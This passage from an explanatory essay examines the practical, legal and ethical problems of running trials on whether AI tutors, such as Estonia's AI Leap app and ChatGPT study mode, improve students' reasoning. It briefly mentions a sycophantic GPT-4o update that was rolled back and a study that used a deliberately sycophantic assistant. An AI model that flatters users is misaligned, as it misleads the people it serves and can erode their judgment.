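GPT-4o was updated once every ten weeks. At that pace, the version being studied would be replaced before even a three-month follow-up ended, and a 12-month trial would span about five updates. Estonian students got their app in late January 2026. If the impact results appear at the start of the 2027/28 school year, they will cover use that began 19 months earlier, or about eight updates at the same pace.

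A developer can keep a small random group of users, known as a holdout group, on the old version until the follow-up is over. This preserves the comparison between versions, but the company has to keep running an old model, and those users miss every improvement, including safety fixes. When OpenAI rolled back the sycophantic GPT-4o update, for instance, a holdout would have left some people on a version the company already considered a mistake, so any holdout needs a rule for ending it early.

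The developer could also enrol new people every month. Once the first group finished, it would get a result each month, although each result would still be three months old. To detect an effect of 0.1 with the losses in the table, it would need about 9,000 new volunteers a month, or 108,000 a year.

The best way to deal with the delay is probably to test something that stays in use when the model is replaced. Study mode consists mainly of instructions, so OpenAI could randomly assign people to have those instructions or not, and give both groups each new model as it came out. After a year, the comparison would show whether the instructions had helped on average across the year's models. It wouldn't show whether they had stopped helping with the latest models, or measure the effects of changes OpenAI had made by training the model itself.

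OpenAI seems to intend something similar for its Learning Lab, a network of outside researchers whose collaborations should "persist across future model releases". The company accepts that some answers may take years but also wants quicker studies that offer useful signals now.

### People who use several assistants

A student who dislikes a tutor that asks questions can open an ordinary chatbot in another tab. According to Apolitical, between 64% and 90% of Estonian students used commercial AI tools for schoolwork before AI Leap began. ERR News' *Students may not be interested in using AI developed with state participation* quotes Visak asking why anyone with a device that "answers everything" would choose a model that asks "annoying questions instead".

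Many didn't. By May 2026, AI Leap had invited 19,674 students to open an account for the ChatGPT app. Of these, 12,417 had done so and 5,705 used it in a month, which is 29% of those invited. Low use is a serious problem for a trial, because

measured effect = effect on users × (share of users in the assigned group − share of users in the comparison group).

Suppose the app improves its users' judgment by 0.1 standard deviations. If 29% of the assigned group uses it and nobody in the comparison group does, the measured effect is 0.029, and the trial needs about 18,700 people per group instead of 1,570. If 10% of the comparison group uses something equivalent, the effect shrinks to 0.019 and the required size rises to about 43,500 per group.

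Researchers can estimate the effect on users by dividing the measured effect by the difference in use, here 0.29. But this also divides the error by 0.29, so they still need to recruit more people. The method also assumes that the offer doesn't affect students who never open the app, which is false if their classmates pass on what they have learned or if teachers change their lessons.

Assigning whole schools or classes prevents some of this mixing but makes estimates much less precise. Judging by the width of its confidence interval, the Sierra Leone trial of Gemini, with 1,763 students, was about as precise as a trial of 300 students assigned individually.

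How much contamination matters depends on what the developer wants to know. A company deciding whether to offer a questioning mode should measure the diluted effect, because real users can ignore the mode or switch to another assistant. A researcher testing whether questioning improves judgment has to get people to use the mode. Paid volunteers could agree to use one assistant for a month and report any others they use, but they may not behave like ordinary users.

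Other assistants can also spoil the final test. A person at home can paste each question into a rival chatbot, and the supposedly unaided score then measures the chatbot's reasoning instead of the person's. Schools can prevent this by supervising students in a room, but a company with users all over the world would have to pay for test centres or watch people through their cameras, which many volunteers would refuse.

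### Linking conversations to later tests

To learn whether an assistant changed someone's reasoning, a developer has to link what that person wrote to their score on a test months later. OpenAI says its data are de-identified, but following the same learner over time requires a code that connects their records. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), data with such a code still count as personal data for anyone who can trace the code back to the person.

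The conversations are also more sensitive than a typical school record. In GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools*, Visak observes that students use AI tools like diaries and mix schoolwork with personal matters. A chat that begins with algebra may turn to an eating disorder. The GDPR requires a legal basis for any use of personal data, and a further ground, such as explicit consent, for data about health, religion, sexuality or political opinions. People can withdraw consent at any time. The GDPR gives scientific research some extra freedom, but whether a company's work on its own product qualifies is disputable. The EU's AI Act also generally treats systems that evaluate learning outcomes in schools as high-risk and imposes further duties on them.

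The United States has no general federal privacy law of this kind. The Common Rule requires ethical review and usually informed consent for research that federal agencies fund or conduct, so a company that experiments on its own users with its own money can often avoid it. A law called FERPA restricts what schools may disclose from students' records, with an exception for some studies done on the schools' behalf. Another, COPPA, requires a parent's consent before online services collect personal data from children under 13. Some states, including California, give residents broader rights over their data.

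Legal obstacles delayed Estonia's AI Leap, which was due to start in September 2025. Schools had no legal basis for using AI apps in lessons and the rules for minors' data weren't ready, so parliament had to change the law in December. According to Visak, students' chats now legally count as private correspondence, which teachers can't read without the student's explicit consent, and Estonians are still debating whether researchers may use the data.

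Even a careful programme can't eliminate the risk. A risk assessment that AI Leap commissioned from the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics lists 12 risks, including that unauthorised people could access the data and that someone could use the data against the interests of students or teachers.

For adults, the best starting point is an opt-in panel, a group of volunteers who agree to the linking, know how long it will last and can leave. Volunteers differ from other users and are probably more curious or more worried about AI. If researchers randomly assign them to versions after they join, the comparison is still fair, but the results may not apply to people who would never volunteer.

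Researchers can also do much of the analysis without reading anyone's chats. The company can run the classifiers inside its own systems and pass on only the labels, although outsiders then can't check whether the labels are right. Differential privacy can further protect published averages by adding random noise, so that the result is almost equally likely whether or not any one person took part.

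The noise adds little error to averages. Suppose a trial compares two groups of 1,570 people on a test marked out of 100, and scores have a standard deviation of 10. At a common level of protection, one person's participation can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most 2.7. This requires adding noise with a standard deviation of about 0.09 points to each group's average, and the trial would need roughly an eighth more people to make up for it.

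Protecting a single user's score in the same way would require noise with a standard deviation of 141 points on a 100-point test. Some methods train a model privately by pooling many users in each update, but they also work by masking what is particular to one person, which is the information required for credit assignment.

Withdrawal of consent is harder to honor in training than in evaluation. If someone leaves a panel, researchers can delete their data and recalculate the average. But if that person's scores have already been used to train a model, the company would have to retrain it to be sure of removing their influence.

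### Giving people the worse version

In January 2012, Facebook ran a week-long experiment on 689,003 users. It hid some positive posts from one group and some negative posts from another, then checked the words users chose in their own posts. People who saw fewer positive posts wrote slightly less positively, and those who saw fewer negative posts wrote slightly more positively. None of the effects exceeded 0.02 standard deviations. When the study appeared in 2014, many people were outraged that Facebook had tried to alter users' moods without asking. The company had treated acceptance of its general data policy as consent. Two of the researchers had ties to Cornell University, but Cornell had not reviewed the experiment because Facebook had carried it out itself. The journal later published a note of concern about consent.

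An experiment on judgment would go further than Facebook's, since it would try to change how people think for months. A sentence in the terms of service would be a poor way to get users' consent to that.

There is also a good argument for running randomized trials. Companies change their assistants for everyone several times a year without knowing how the changes affect people's reasoning. A trial would measure those effects while exposing only half its participants to the new version. If nobody knows which version is better, assigning people at random treats neither group unfairly. Doctors rely on the same reasoning when they test drugs.

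That argument covers comparing two versions the company would willingly release, but not testing an assistant that researchers have deliberately made sycophantic to see what damage it does. People can still agree to such a study, as participants in the three-week sycophancy experiment did, but they need a fuller explanation afterwards and someone outside the company who can stop the study.

Checking for harm before a study ends makes false positives more likely. If researchers look at the results five times and stop whenever the difference is significant at the 5% level, they will wrongly find a difference about 14% of the time when the assistants are equally good. To prevent this, they have to set a stricter threshold for each look, which means recruiting a few more people. Consent can also affect behaviour, because people who know that researchers are studying their judgment may think harder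 than usual. This should happen about equally in both groups, but it could shrink the difference between the assistants.

### Companies that grade themselves

A company that sells an assistant gains when people use it more, but a user whose judgment improves may need it less. The company also chooses the measures, runs the graders and decides what to publish. OpenAI's suite includes engagement in two of its five components. An engaged student may well be learning, but engagement also helps sell subscriptions, so a company has a reason to give it too much weight.

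AI Leap offers a small example of how quickly approval can get ahead of learning. In a survey of 182 students in spring 2026, average satisfaction was 3.07, against a target of 4.2. The programme also asked how likely students were to recommend the app. The share of enthusiasts was 20%, and the share of critics was 27.5 percentage points higher. Students complained that it "asks too many questions" and that ordinary ChatGPT was better. (Some of the roughly 900 students who had tried the app the previous autumn liked being asked questions, so opinions vary.)

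TI-Hüpe plans to make the app's behaviour "more flexible" in 2026/27, a year before it expects to know the programme's effect on learning. Its slides give no reason for the change, which may be sensible, since a tutor can't help people who won't use it. But the complaints arrived within months, and the impact results will take years. A company with paying customers would feel more pressure to respond to complaints before it had those results.

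Companies can also publish results too briefly for anyone to assess them. At the first meeting of the Learning Lab, OpenAI's chief economist and a professor presented a study from Bocconi University. OpenAI reported in one sentence that AI improved the quality of students' work and that training in critical thinking made the work more original. SCALE Initiative's *OpenAI launches Learning Lab to build evidence base for AI in education* notes that the material gave no details of the design, sample or methods.

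The obvious remedy is to use outside researchers, provided that they assign people to model versions themselves, give the final test on their own platform, register the main outcome in advance and can publish without the company's permission. The Estonian study partly meets these conditions, since the University of Tartu leads it and can use standardised tests alongside the chats, but OpenAI is both a research partner and the supplier of the product. Working with independent researchers also takes the company time and means revealing some information about unreleased versions. Researchers who need the company's data for their next study also have a reason not to offend it.

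Buyers have more leverage than researchers. Estonia's government could insist on a ban on training and a say in how the app behaves because it was bringing 20,000 students. AI Leap's chief operations officer told Irish politicians that the programme will wait for an impact study before it approaches primary pupils, according to the Irish Examiner's *Oireachtas committee hears how Estonian schools use AI app to boost critical thinking*. The programme isn't waiting to expand among older students, and plans to add new tenth-grade classes and vocational schools, a group of 38,000, in 2026/27.

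A school system could go further and renew a contract only if students who had used the assistant did at least as well on a test taken without it as students who hadn't used it. The supplier would then lose money if its assistant made students dependent. It would also have a strong incentive to teach to the test, so the school system would have to keep the questions secret and change them every year.
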